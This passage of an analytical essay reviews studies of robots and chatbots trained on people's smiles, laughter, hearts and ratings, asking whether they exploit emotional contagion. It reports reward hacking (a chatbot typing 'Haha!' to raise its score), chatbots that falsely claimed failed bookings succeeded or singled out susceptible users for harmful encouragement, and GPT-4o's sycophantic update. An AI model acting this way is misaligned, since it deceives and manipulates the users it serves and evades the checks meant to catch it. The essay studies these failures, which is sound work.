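Another possible explanation is that the 12 people who happened to start with the learning robot were more inclined to laugh, which would also put them ahead in both sessions. The two groups rated their own sense of humour about equally, but nobody measured how much they smiled before the robot began. Comparing each person's two sessions removes this problem, and that comparison found no significant difference. However, if moods carried over from the first session to the second, the comparison would have hidden some of the benefit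 of learning.

Weber and colleagues also report that one in six people who met the learning robot first laughed less with it than with the random one, compared with two in three who met it second. If there were no ties, 18 of the 24 people laughed more in their first session, whichever robot they had, and 14 laughed more with the learning robot. People may therefore have laughed less in the second session partly because they had tired of Reeti, as Provine's students tired of the laugh box.

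Carry-over from earlier jokes would be a problem for the robot's learning as well as for experimenters. A robot that starts with bad jokes could get few smiles for good ones later and wrongly learn to avoid those jokes. In the virtual-dog experiment, a bad start made people more generous with later praise, but a comedian's bad start may make the audience less receptive, so the robot would have little reason to start badly on purpose.

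### A sense of humour or a funny face

The learning robot soon developed favourites. The table gives the share of sessions in which Reeti chose some category at least that many times.

| Times chosen, out of 25 | Learning robot | Random robot |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 88% | 17% |
| 8 or more | 75% | 4% |
| 9 or more | 71% | 0% |
| 10 or more | 50% | 0% |
| 12 or more | 35% | 0% |

Weber and colleagues take this narrowing as a sign that the reward worked. But a robot that picks the option it currently rates highest nine times out of ten will tend to repeat itself even if the reactions are mostly noise. The narrowing shows that Reeti acted on its estimates, but those estimates may not have matched anyone's taste.

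Neither paper reports which categories Reeti came to prefer. The published results don't show whether it learned its listeners' humour, for example that one liked a certain kind of joke and another liked silly noises, or learned to pull faces at nearly everyone.

Even if Reeti did learn to pull faces, that would not necessarily be reward hacking, because funny faces are a legitimate part of a comedian's act. The faces could also make listeners smile without emotional contagion, because listeners may just find them funny, as the children may have found Tega's yawn funny.

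The sessions with the random robot could help show what the faces contributed. They contained 600 actions, so if the nine categories came up equally often, about 200 were jokes with a grimace and 200 were jokes without one. The difference in average reward between the two groups would estimate how much a grimace adds to a joke. If the reactions were independent, samples of that size could detect an effect of about d = 0.28. However, the comparison could not separate amusement from contagion.

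People's opinions did not clearly favour the learning robot. They sometimes rated the random version higher, for example on how likeable Reeti was and how funny its faces were. Overall, 54% preferred the version they met second, 25% preferred the one they met first, and the rest could not say. Weber and colleagues suspect that people enjoyed the random robot's variety. If so, a robot that keeps repeating whatever last made people laugh may become tedious before its reward drops enough to change its behaviour.

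### Robot comedians with programmed delivery

Experiments that deliberately vary a robot's delivery give better evidence that delivery affects the audience's facial expressions. In *Robot Comedy Lab*, Katevas, Healey and Harris (2015) put a life-size humanoid robot on stage at London's Barbican Centre for two nights. The robot followed a fixed script while SHORE scored, from 0 to 100, how happy 41 audience members looked.

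Happiness averaged 44.2 before a punchline, 44.8 during it and 47.1 in the two seconds afterwards, so Weber's team started measuring at the punchline. When the robot pointed at the audience, the happiness score rose from 42.3 to 52.2, about three times as much as after a typical punchline. The robot also said "you go first" as it pointed, so the line may have caused some of the rise. Two other gestures had no reliable effect. When the robot looked at someone, their score did not change, but it fell three points after the robot looked away.

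Katevas and colleagues had predicted the effect of gaze because they assumed that people direct their expressions at the performer, however funny they find the jokes. A robot rewarded with these scores could therefore increase its reward by pointing and holding people's gaze, without telling better jokes.

*Comedians in Cafes Getting Data* (2020) tested how timing and adaptivity affected live audiences' responses to a robot comedian, Jon. According to Oregon State University's *Naomi Fitter and Jon the Robot*, the badly timed version waited five seconds after every joke, while the well-timed one continued when the laughter died down. Good timing made Jon significantly funnier in the 32 recorded performances described in IEEE Spectrum's *What's the Deal With Robot Comedy*. Adapting Jon's words to the audience improved the response to individual jokes but not to the whole show.

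In The Guardian's *A robot walks into a bar*, the researcher Robert Walton says that care robots could use comic timing to cheer people up, but worries that humour can also be used coercively.

In *Multimodal Joke Generation and Paralinguistic Personalization for a Socially-Aware Robot*, Ritschel, Kiderle and colleagues later proposed a version of Reeti that learns its delivery by adjusting the pitch, volume and speed of its voice and the pause before the punchline. Smiles made up three quarters of the reward and laughter one quarter, and Reeti kept measuring them for 2.5 seconds after the joke to catch late reactions. Reeti smiled at 80% of punchlines and laughed after 30% of jokes. It could not learn to change those rates, but it could learn to sound more cheerful. The researchers tested the learning only on simulated listeners, who rewarded Reeti for matching their preferred voice settings,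 so contagion could not arise.

Studies of other adaptive comedians have not settled whether adapting helps. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025) describes a 2011 robot that chose its next joke from the audience's reactions, and suggests that audiences may have been judging the novelty as well as the comedy. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Human, Funnier*, built an online AI comedian that changed its pace and material when people pressed "haha" and applause buttons. Its 32 viewers found it funnier when it joked about being an AI, but the shows with and without those jokes both had the buttons, so the experiment did not test whether adapting helped. The order of the two shows did not significantly affect the ratings, so carry-over from one show to the next is not inevitable in comedy, at least when measured by people's opinions.

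### A chatbot that could laugh at its own jokes

In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) trained a chatbot to be good-humoured in simulated office conversations. A second language model stood in for the audience, and part of the reward depended on how likely that model was to begin its next reply with laughter.

Adding "Haha!" to the chatbot's own message raised this probability in 88% of 500 conversations, by a factor of nearly 600 on average. Larson's humour score puts the probability on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. The added laugh can raise this score by up to 0.35, while the final round of training raised it by only 0.009. The audience model had probably learned from human writing that people laugh in response to laughter, so a chatbot could exploit this contagion without anyone laughing.

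Laughter from the other speaker also raised the chatbot's score, whether or not the chatbot had been funny. Larson therefore removed laughter from both speakers' messages before scoring them. This eliminated the gain from "Haha!" and "lol", but three emoji and "xD" still produced most of it. The fix also discards the other speaker's laughter, which is sometimes good evidence that a joke worked.

The trained chatbot did not learn to exploit the remaining loophole. It used each unblocked expression in at most 15 of every 16,000 messages, so training had almost no examples to reinforce. If a chatbot already put such an emoji in one message in ten, the earlier formula for the push towards smiling implies that training would push it about a hundred times as hard for the same gain.

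## Chatbots rewarded for the mood or approval of real and simulated users

The audience for Larson's chatbot was another language model, but earlier researchers used what real people typed. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 chatbots online, recorded 14,232 exchanges with users, and trained new chatbots on the records. For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated this with about 45,000 exchanges and different rewards.

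These were small models trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, and their replies often made little sense. They learned only from the records, so they could not experiment on people during training. But the records came from chatbots with many styles, so the new chatbots could learn from a wide range of tones.

### Whose words earned the reward

The 2019 reward combined seven measures. One was a sentiment score based on which emoji the software DeepMoji predicted would suit the user's message. The chatbot also earned reward when the user's mood improved during the chat, when the user typed "ha", wrote more words or stayed longer, and when its own message was close in meaning to the user's. The last measure gave it half a point for using a question word and half a point for a question mark. About 70% of the weight depended on the user's words or on how long they stayed.

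For the 2020 version, Jaques and colleagues computed 30 possible rewards, checked which were higher for messages that users had upvoted, and kept eight.

| Reward | Weight | Whose words it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 0.10 | User's |
| Laughter | 0.10 | User's |
| Shared words | 0.15 | Both |
| Similar meaning | 0.15 | Both |
| Positive sentiment | 0.10 | Chatbot's |
| Asking questions | 0.10 | Chatbot's |
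| Little repetition within a message | 0.15 | Chatbot's |
| Little repetition within a conversation | 0.15 | Chatbot's |

Only a fifth of this reward depends on the user's words alone. A chatbot can earn half of the reward whatever the user types, and it can raise the similarity scores by repeating what the user has just said. Only the scores for the user's own sentiment and laughter can therefore show that the chatbot drew a reaction, since the total can rise without one.

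### A penalty that blocks gibberish but allows cheerfulness

A chatbot that chases reward can stop producing sensible language. To prevent this, Jaques and colleagues penalised each new chatbot for drifting away from the original language model. Training maximised

(expected reward) / c − KL(new chatbot, original model),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to words. The constant c, which was 2, sets how much the reward counts against the penalty.

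For a single choice between replies, the best policy under this formula is

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / c).

If one reply earns 2 points more than the alternatives, its odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. The probability of a cheerful reply that the original model would have given 10% of the time rises to 23%, while that of a string of gibberish that started at one in a million stays below three in a million. The penalty protects against strange ways of earning reward, but it does much less to discourage cheerful remarks because they are ordinary language.

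Chatbots trained without the penalty asked a question in every message and always used the maximum length of 30 words or word fragments, but the questions were often nonsense. The chatbots could earn the question reward with just a question word and a question mark, even if no user reacted. A chatbot that can earn reward from both its own words and other people's will probably exploit its own first, because it controls them directly.

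### The tone the chatbots adopted

Jaques and colleagues noticed that the chatbots they had trained on users' reactions became more polite, cheerful and supportive, and then measured the change by counting phrases such as "glad", "happy" and "you're not alone". The 2019 reward did not score the chatbots' own cheerfulness, so they probably learned this tone because better reactions had followed it in the records. A chatbot rewarded only for users' laughter became the most cheerful and supportive. The 2020 reward did score the chatbot's own sentiment, so a cheerful tone in that study is much weaker evidence of this.

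The records could have made cheerful replies look more effective than they were, because a user who is already in a good mood may draw cheerful replies from a chatbot and keep writing cheerfully whatever the chatbot does. Training the chatbots on the preceding conversation as well as the last message partly corrects for this. The laughter-trained chatbot shows the risk, since it did not clearly get more laughs from new users despite its tone. Laughter was also very rare in the chats, so it had few examples to learn from.

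Live tests give better evidence because they show how new people react to the finished chatbots. In a 2020 test, 80 raters recruited online each chatted with several chatbots, for at least six turns per chat, and gave 600 sets of ratings in total. The table shows the sum of five ratings (quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy), each out of 7, and a combined score for how positively the raters reacted during the chat itself, in standard deviations from the average.

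| Chatbot | Total rating (5 to 35) | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 16.0 | −0.04 |
| Trained on the rewards, no penalty | 8.7 | 0.01 |
| Trained with the penalty, version 1 | 12.2 | 0.10 |
| Trained with the penalty, version 2 | 11.3 | 0.25 |

With the penalty, the trained chatbots drew more positive sentiment and more laughter than the original model, but people rated them lower. Jaques and colleagues blamed the lower ratings mainly on repetition, and the biggest gap was in diversity. So people may not have disliked the cheerful tone.

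The researchers also trained eight chatbots, each on a single reward. The one rewarded for users' positive sentiment got the highest quality rating, 2.60 out of 7, close to the original model's 2.65. The one rewarded for its own positive sentiment got the lowest, 1.90, but drew the most positive reactions of the eight (0.14, compared with 0.05 for the chatbot rewarded for users' sentiment).

This is the closest these studies come to measuring the own-expression effect. The reward for that chatbot did not depend on the user, yet users wrote more positively to it than to the original model. However, the chatbot also became very repetitive, so its tone was not the only change. The paper gives no margins of error for users' reactions, so the gap between 0.14 and 0.05 may be noise.

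A more positive reply also doesn't mean that the user felt happier. In one published exchange, a chatbot wishes the user a great day and the user thanks it for being sweet. DeepMoji would presumably score the thanks as positive, but most people would thank anyone who wished them a great day.

### HappyBot and the predicted reply

A chatbot can also be rewarded based on a prediction of how the user will reply. In *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model to predict, from a user's message and a chatbot's answer, whether the user's next message would be positive or negative. It was right about 71% of the time. They used the prediction as the chatbot's reward, combined with ordinary training on human conversations to keep the language readable.

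For comparison, Shin and colleagues trained a second chatbot that earned reward for the positive sentiment of its own replies. Crowd workers then rated replies to 50 conversations on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Chatbot | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sentiment reward | 3.01 | 3.17 | 2.97 |
| Rewarded for its own sentiment | 3.18 | 3.19 | 3.14 |
| Rewarded for the user's predicted sentiment | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.33 |
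| Human replies | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

One user described freezing just before a roller-coaster ride. The chatbot rewarded for its own sentiment said it sounded like fun, while the one rewarded for the user's predicted sentiment guessed that the user had been scared. So rewarding a chatbot for other people's moods does not always favour cheerful replies. If the reward model has learned that people respond better to understanding than to misplaced enthusiasm, the chatbot may learn to show understanding.

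HappyBot falls between chatbots trained with real users and those trained with simulated ones, because its reward model learned from people's conversations but no user answered the chatbot during training. If people answer cheerful messages cheerfully, the reward model could have learned to predict that, and the chatbot could have exploited it. The crowd workers who judged HappyBot's replies were not the people it was talking to, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone's mood improved.

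### Simulated users with a mood score

Language models can now play the user for a whole conversation. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3 in this role to train Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open-weight model, to support people in distress.

1. The simulator received a character to play, with a personality, a recent problem and a hidden wish, such as wanting praise or practical advice.
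2. After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator wrote down what the character thought of it and changed the character's emotion score, which ran from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction.
3. It then answered as the character would in that mood.
4. At the end of the conversation, the chatbot's reward was the final emotion score divided by 100.

Training raised the average final score from 13.3 to 79.2 on 100 new scenarios. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user as happy as possible rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. These results are from the best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply. A version trained the same way without that step scored 61.7.

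The chatbot also praised users more and used what Wang and colleagues call "deep empathy" about eight times as often. This category covers identifying a person's unspoken feelings, agreeing with their view, and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which a chatbot would have to invent. The paper does not show how much each contributed to the rise. The chatbot still rarely gave advice, but its advice began to improve the simulated user's mood instead of worsening it.

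Wang and colleagues found that longer replies did not explain the gains, but length is only one way the chatbot could have gamed the reward. They also argue that a wide range of simulated users makes reward hacking harder. However, the same model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in training and in the main test, so the chatbot may have learned to get good reactions from that model in particular.

Some of the 500 training scenarios also rewarded flattery. In 66, the user wanted to hear that they were not at fault, and in 57, the user wanted praise for what they had done, so agreement or praise earned the reward in about a quarter of conversations. In another 132, the user wanted a critical analysis or help with self-reflection. To earn the most, a chatbot therefore had to work out which users wanted flattery rather than flatter everyone.

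### What a simulated user can catch

A simulated user has no face, so it cannot catch a mood by copying a smile. Its mood depends only on its model and instructions. *RLVER* instructed the simulator to judge whether each reply suited the character's goals and hidden wish, and provided a written background specifying which kinds of reply would raise or lower the character's mood. It did not instruct the simulator to raise the character's mood in response to a cheerful tone.

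It might have done so anyway, just as Larson's simulated audience became far more likely to laugh when the chatbot typed "Haha!" A designer could also add or forbid contagion with one sentence in the instructions. Either way, the result would show how the simulator behaves and would still need to be checked on people.

Wang and colleagues tested two user simulators, one easier to please than the other. The standard one simulated a user who could respond well to general encouragement even if the chatbot had missed the user's hidden wish. The stricter one simulated a user who revealed less and wanted the chatbot to address the wish itself. On the same set of replies, the standard simulator's mood rose after 52% and the stricter one's after 33%.

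The stricter simulator gives less reward for generic warmth, but it trained a worse chatbot. That chatbot scored 66.4 on the standard test, against 79.2 for the one trained with the more lenient simulator, and 44.7 against 59.6 on a test with strict users. The researchers suggest that a strict simulator gives a chatbot early in training too little positive feedback to learn from. Making users immune to empty warmth may therefore slow down the learning that designers want.

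Wang and colleagues call their rewards "verifiable" because the simulator writes out a reason for every change in mood. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes empathetic dialogue as "inherently non-verifiable" because no single answer is correct. The second description seems more accurate, since anyone can read the simulator's reasons but there is no actual feeling to check them against.

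### Later versions of the reward

Later systems changed what the score measures. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks how upset the simulated user is and how willing they are to trust and engage with the chatbot. The final score compares each quantity with a realistic good outcome for that scenario. For example, if a user's anger starts at 80 and a good outcome would be 40, a chatbot that brings it down to 60 gets half of the available credit for anger. A chatbot that brings it down to 40 gets full credit, and calming the user further earns nothing more.

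Without the cap, the reward would keep rising with the user's mood, giving the chatbot an incentive to keep flattering someone who is already content. However, during training Zhu and colleagues also rewarded the chatbot for every improvement from one turn to the next, and that reward has no such cap. Their training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, another small model, from −22.4 to 22.4 on a scale from −100 (a breakdown) to 100 (a good outcome).

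Models did well at comforting users and building rapport but struggled when users pressed them to give up a boundary. In those scenarios, a good outcome required the chatbot to hold firm and leave the user less frustrated. The score measures only the user's state, so a chatbot might earn reward by giving in, unless the simulated user's script prevents it.

In *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot with simulated users who varied in how openly they talked, how upset they were and how much they trusted the chatbot. The least trusting users rejected generic reassurance. The researchers adapted the training to the chatbot's ability by concentrating on the kinds of user it satisfied about half the time. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 53.9 to 79.2 on the benchmark that Wang's team used,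 about 7 points more than when all kinds of user were sampled equally.

Wei and colleagues kept the simulator fixed while the chatbot learned. If both had learned, they argue, the simulator might have become too easily pleased, and nobody could have told whether a rising score meant the chatbot had improved. Real people also change, for example when they tire of a repeated laugh.

Other designers reward the reply itself rather than the user's mood. *Kardia-R1* (2025) scores each reply against a written list of criteria. *Echo-N1* (2025) adds the scores of two reward models, one for empathy and one for a "captivating, human-like conversational style", and aims to prevent reward hacking. With such rewards, a chatbot gains nothing directly by changing a user's mood. But it can still learn to sound warm, without any emotional contagion, if the criteria or reward models score warm replies higher.

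### Simulated approval and manipulation

Simulated users can also give ratings, like the thumbs-up and hearts that companies collect from the public. Williams and colleagues tested four settings, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, as the chatbot and language models supplying the users' feedback. Their chatbots learned harmful ways of pleasing users within a few rounds.

| Setting | Situation | What training produced |
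|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encouragement, and even advice on how to do it |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claims that the booking succeeded, or attempts to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Messages that leave out the risks |
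| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Strong agreement, even with extreme views |

Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity and then rated the chatbot more highly. The booking setting is more realistic. The user could not see the tool's error message, so anyone might have thanked the chatbot for a ticket that did not exist.

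Most people would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. The researchers therefore ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users, only some of whom would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users would approve, the chatbot learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At first the susceptible users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint, as long as something in the descriptions set them apart.

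A chatbot can learn to manipulate a small minority of users if it can tell them apart from the rest. Suppose a manipulative reply raises the chance of approval from 20% to 70% among the susceptible 2% of users and changes nothing for anyone else. Overall approval rises only from 20% to 21%. By the sample-size formula for proportions, a learner that cannot tell users apart would need about 25,500 conversations per option to detect this, while one that can would need about 12 susceptible users per option, which it would meet in about 600 conversations. If other users dislike the manipulative reply, the learner that cannot tell users apart would avoid it, but the other would still use it on the people it works on.

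The same reasoning applies to cheerfulness, which divided people in the case of the smiling teacher Michael. Even if an experiment finds that a cheerful tone has no effect on average, a learner may still use it selectively.

### Remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. But the chatbots then did better on published safety tests, which made them look safer than they were. Even without the safety examples in training, tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to distinguish the manipulative chatbots from the original one.

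The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions, including one that graded harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets, but the chatbot learned a less obvious way to avoid bad ratings, which was to discourage people from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

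In the therapy and politics settings, the filter detected most of the harmful replies, but the chatbots still learned to give them. Some borderline conversations passed the filter, and training on those pushed the chatbots further towards harmful replies. Cheerfulness would be even harder to filter out, because a filter that checks for harm would generally let friendly messages through.

### Manipulation without contagion

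These experiments show that a language model can learn to exploit feedback, even from a small group, but not that it can do so by spreading a mood, because the chatbots gained approval through what they told people. A user who hears that a booking has succeeded is pleased by the news, even if the chatbot delivers it flatly. Similarly, students in the dice game smiled when an opponent frowned, because the frown meant that the students had won.

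A test for contagion would need a chatbot to report the failed booking truthfully in both a cheerful and a neutral tone, with the same facts and offer of help. If people rated the cheerful version higher, the difference would be due to tone, though politeness could explain it as well as contagion could. Williams and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they had no real users. They argue that training on real users would be too expensive and could be unethical in settings like these, and they cite a separate study in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who rated them. That study also examined what the models claimed was true, not the mood they expressed.

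## Chatbots trained on hearts and thumbs-up from the public

Companies with popular chatbots collect users' reactions every day, and some use them for training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn heart emojis and then tested those versions on the public.

### Turning hearts into a reward

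Meta AI users leave a heart on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, by pressing and holding a message and choosing the emoji. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. But people who enjoy a chatbot probably leave more hearts and also come back more often, so getting them to leave extra hearts might not bring any more of them back.

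The researchers collected a million messages, a tenth of which had hearts. They trained a reward model to predict, from a message and up to ten turns of conversation, whether the user would leave a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But the model was bad at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes gave the chatbot a lower score for rightly refusing a request. Han and colleagues thought the model would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

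They then trained three versions of a large Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, each scored by a separate reward model, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, and training reinforced the one with the best score. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so a reply scored for hearts did not also have to score well for helpfulness.

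Using a reward model avoids the problem that hearts are rare. By the sample-size formula for proportions, distinguishing a heart rate of 0.1% from one of 0.128% takes about 228,000 prompts per option. The reward model had already learned from 100,000 hearts and could score any reply immediately, so training could favour a slightly warmer reply even though the difference would almost never show in a single conversation. However, the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model stayed fixed during training. If some of those replies annoyed real users, nothing would correct the chatbot before the live test.

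### Ninety-seven extra hearts per million prompts, or 280

Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The figures for hearts in the table are derived from the baseline rate of 0.1%.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
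| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The share of prompts that received a heart rose by 0.0097 and 0.028 percentage points. Even the heavier weight produced only one extra heart for roughly every 3,600 prompts. With all three versions, more than 99.8% of prompts received no heart, so the test provides very little evidence of how most users felt.

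Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because such scores have no natural zero and only the differences between them are meaningful. On the usual scale, a drop of 0.25 means the helpfulness model predicts that people would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time. That is a modest but real loss from a change that was supposed to please users.

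The published margins of error are too narrow. Meta randomised users, but its significance test treated every prompt as independent, although one user can send dozens. Prompts from the same user tend to have similar outcomes, because some people leave hearts often and others never do. If each user sends m prompts, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same user, the true variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance the test assumed. The 9.7% rise (p = .034) would no longer be statistically significant if the variance were 17% larger, and ten prompts per user with a correlation of 0.02 would be enough to cause that. The 28% rise would stay significant unless the variance were about nine times as large, so it is probably real, unless a few very heavy users dominated the test.

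Measuring hearts per prompt can also make the rate rise just because chats get shorter. If chats average ten prompts and one chat in 100 ends with a heart, there is one heart per 1,000 prompts. If the chatbot then ends chats after an average of eight prompts, and one in 100 still ends with a heart, the rate rises by 25% even though nobody has left an extra heart. The chatbots trained on hearts did tend to close conversations, so this may explain part of the increase. Comparing hearts per user would have solved both problems.

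### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Sentiment-analysis software also rated the replies as more positive. Their length barely changed. Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original did.

With the heavier weight, the chatbot sometimes said "Bye!" at every turn, even to users who typed gibberish or just "ok". In another of Meta's examples, a user says hello and the chatbot answers that it was nice chatting.

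The habit of saying goodbye came from the training data. People mostly left hearts as they were finishing a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. A satisfied user who is about to leave will often prompt a farewell from the chatbot and also leave a heart, so farewells and hearts would be correlated even if farewells didn't cause hearts. The chatbot could say goodbye at any point, but it couldn't produce at will the satisfying conversation that usually came first. The agents that Hussain and colleagues trained to laugh may have made the same mistake by imitating a sign that a conversation is going well.

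The conspicuous farewells probably added very few hearts. Even if the word "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, using it in 2.8% of messages instead of 0.72% would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone, closing remarks without the word, or shorter chats.

Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking with the lighter weight and recommend adjusting the weights to limit it. But the use of "bye" nearly tripled with the lighter weight too. Lowering the weight seems to have made the habit less noticeable without removing it.

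### Did people catch the chatbot's cheerfulness?

Some of the evidence fits emotional contagion. The chatbot became more cheerful and received more hearts, and because Meta assigned users at random, the training caused both. Answering "sending love" with a heart also looks a little like returning a smile. Better answers probably don't explain the extra hearts, since helpfulness scores fell. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where people presumably care most about tone.

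However, users choose to click a heart, whereas people often return a smile without intending to. Nobody measured users' moods or checked whether their messages became more cheerful. The training also changed the chatbot's tone, farewells, questions and helpfulness at once, so the test does not isolate the effect of the chatbot's own emotional expression.

Politeness could produce the same result, since a heart is the quickest way to answer a kind message. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that learns from users' reactions and tries to allow for this. A language model first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and thanks for the assistant's effort do not count as one. Meta's reward model did not distinguish hearts given for a good answer from hearts given out of politeness.

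Another possible cause is that some users habitually end chats with a heart. When the chatbot says goodbye, they take the chat to be over and leave one, whatever mood they are in.

We can't conclude much from the concentration of hearts in companionship and role-play either. People already left most hearts in such conversations before the training, so the reward model had the most examples there of what earned hearts. Warmth is also part of the service a companion provides, so some of the extra hearts may have been fair ratings of a companion that had improved.

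As with HappyBot, a reward based on people's reactions taught the chatbot to comfort as well as to cheer. In one example, the user is having a bad day. The higher-scoring reply reassures the user that tough times are temporary and offers sources of support, while the lower-scoring one ends by asking what is wrong. A reply that comforts the user without inviting them to say more may therefore earn a higher reward even if it helps them less.

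Contagion is therefore possible, but the evidence supports it no better than politeness or the closing habit. If users were catching the chatbot's mood, their later messages should have become more cheerful too, even among people who never leave hearts. Meta could have checked this with the same kind of software it used to score the chatbot's tone.

Some positive reactions could also be due to flattery rather than emotional contagion. One high-scoring message tells the user to "keep shining your light" and that they are loved. This is both cheerful and complimentary, so a heart in reply could be a reaction to either the cheerfulness or the compliment.

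### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

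The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

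One reward can weaken another. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward gives an honest reply 1 point more than a flattering one, while users' ratings give the flattering reply 2 points more. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. The two replies score equally when ratings make up one third of the total, and several small changes could together push the ratings' share above that level even if none of them would do so alone.

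OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes only the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that data caused. Some of the trouble also began earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails that company leaders received in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

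Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The two accounts of the warning differ. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but The Decoder, which also draws on the Times report, writes that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found this version, known internally as HH, too sycophantic. HH had won the live comparison because its users came back more often. A company's choice between versions can favour flattery without further training, as in the earlier example of a cheerful and a flat voice.

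Chatbots seem to learn opposite habits from return visits and hearts. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the newspaper's description of the model as "too eager to keep the conversation going". Meta's chatbot began ending conversations too readily after it was trained on hearts, which people tend to give as they leave.

### How flattery differs from contagion

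A chatbot flatters users through what it tells them about themselves, for example that they are right, talented or justified, whereas contagion works through the emotion its message displays. A chatbot could tell someone in a flat tone that their business plan is brilliant, or tell them cheerfully that it will lose money. A thumbs-up for the first message is more likely a response to flattery, while a thumbs-up for the second may be a response to the cheerful tone.

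Flattery also differs from contagion in who changes, because a flatterer moves towards the user's opinion or mood, whereas in contagion from a chatbot the user moves towards the chatbot's mood. A cheerful chatbot that spread its mood would make an angry user less angry, but the April version of GPT-4o fuelled people's anger. It may have kept that anger going by expressing it back to them, which would involve some contagion, but users probably approved because it told them they were right.

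Flattery can also take less obvious forms than praise. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes research in which 11 models protected users' self-image more than people do, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48% of cases, the models took whichever side of a moral conflict the user was on. Neither measure depends on how cheerful the model sounds, so a sober-sounding chatbot could still do badly on both.

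Warmth and agreement are harder to separate in practice, because people usually sound warm when they agree. If warm agreement gets more thumbs-up than cool disagreement, training reinforces both.

### Do users' ratings favour flattery?

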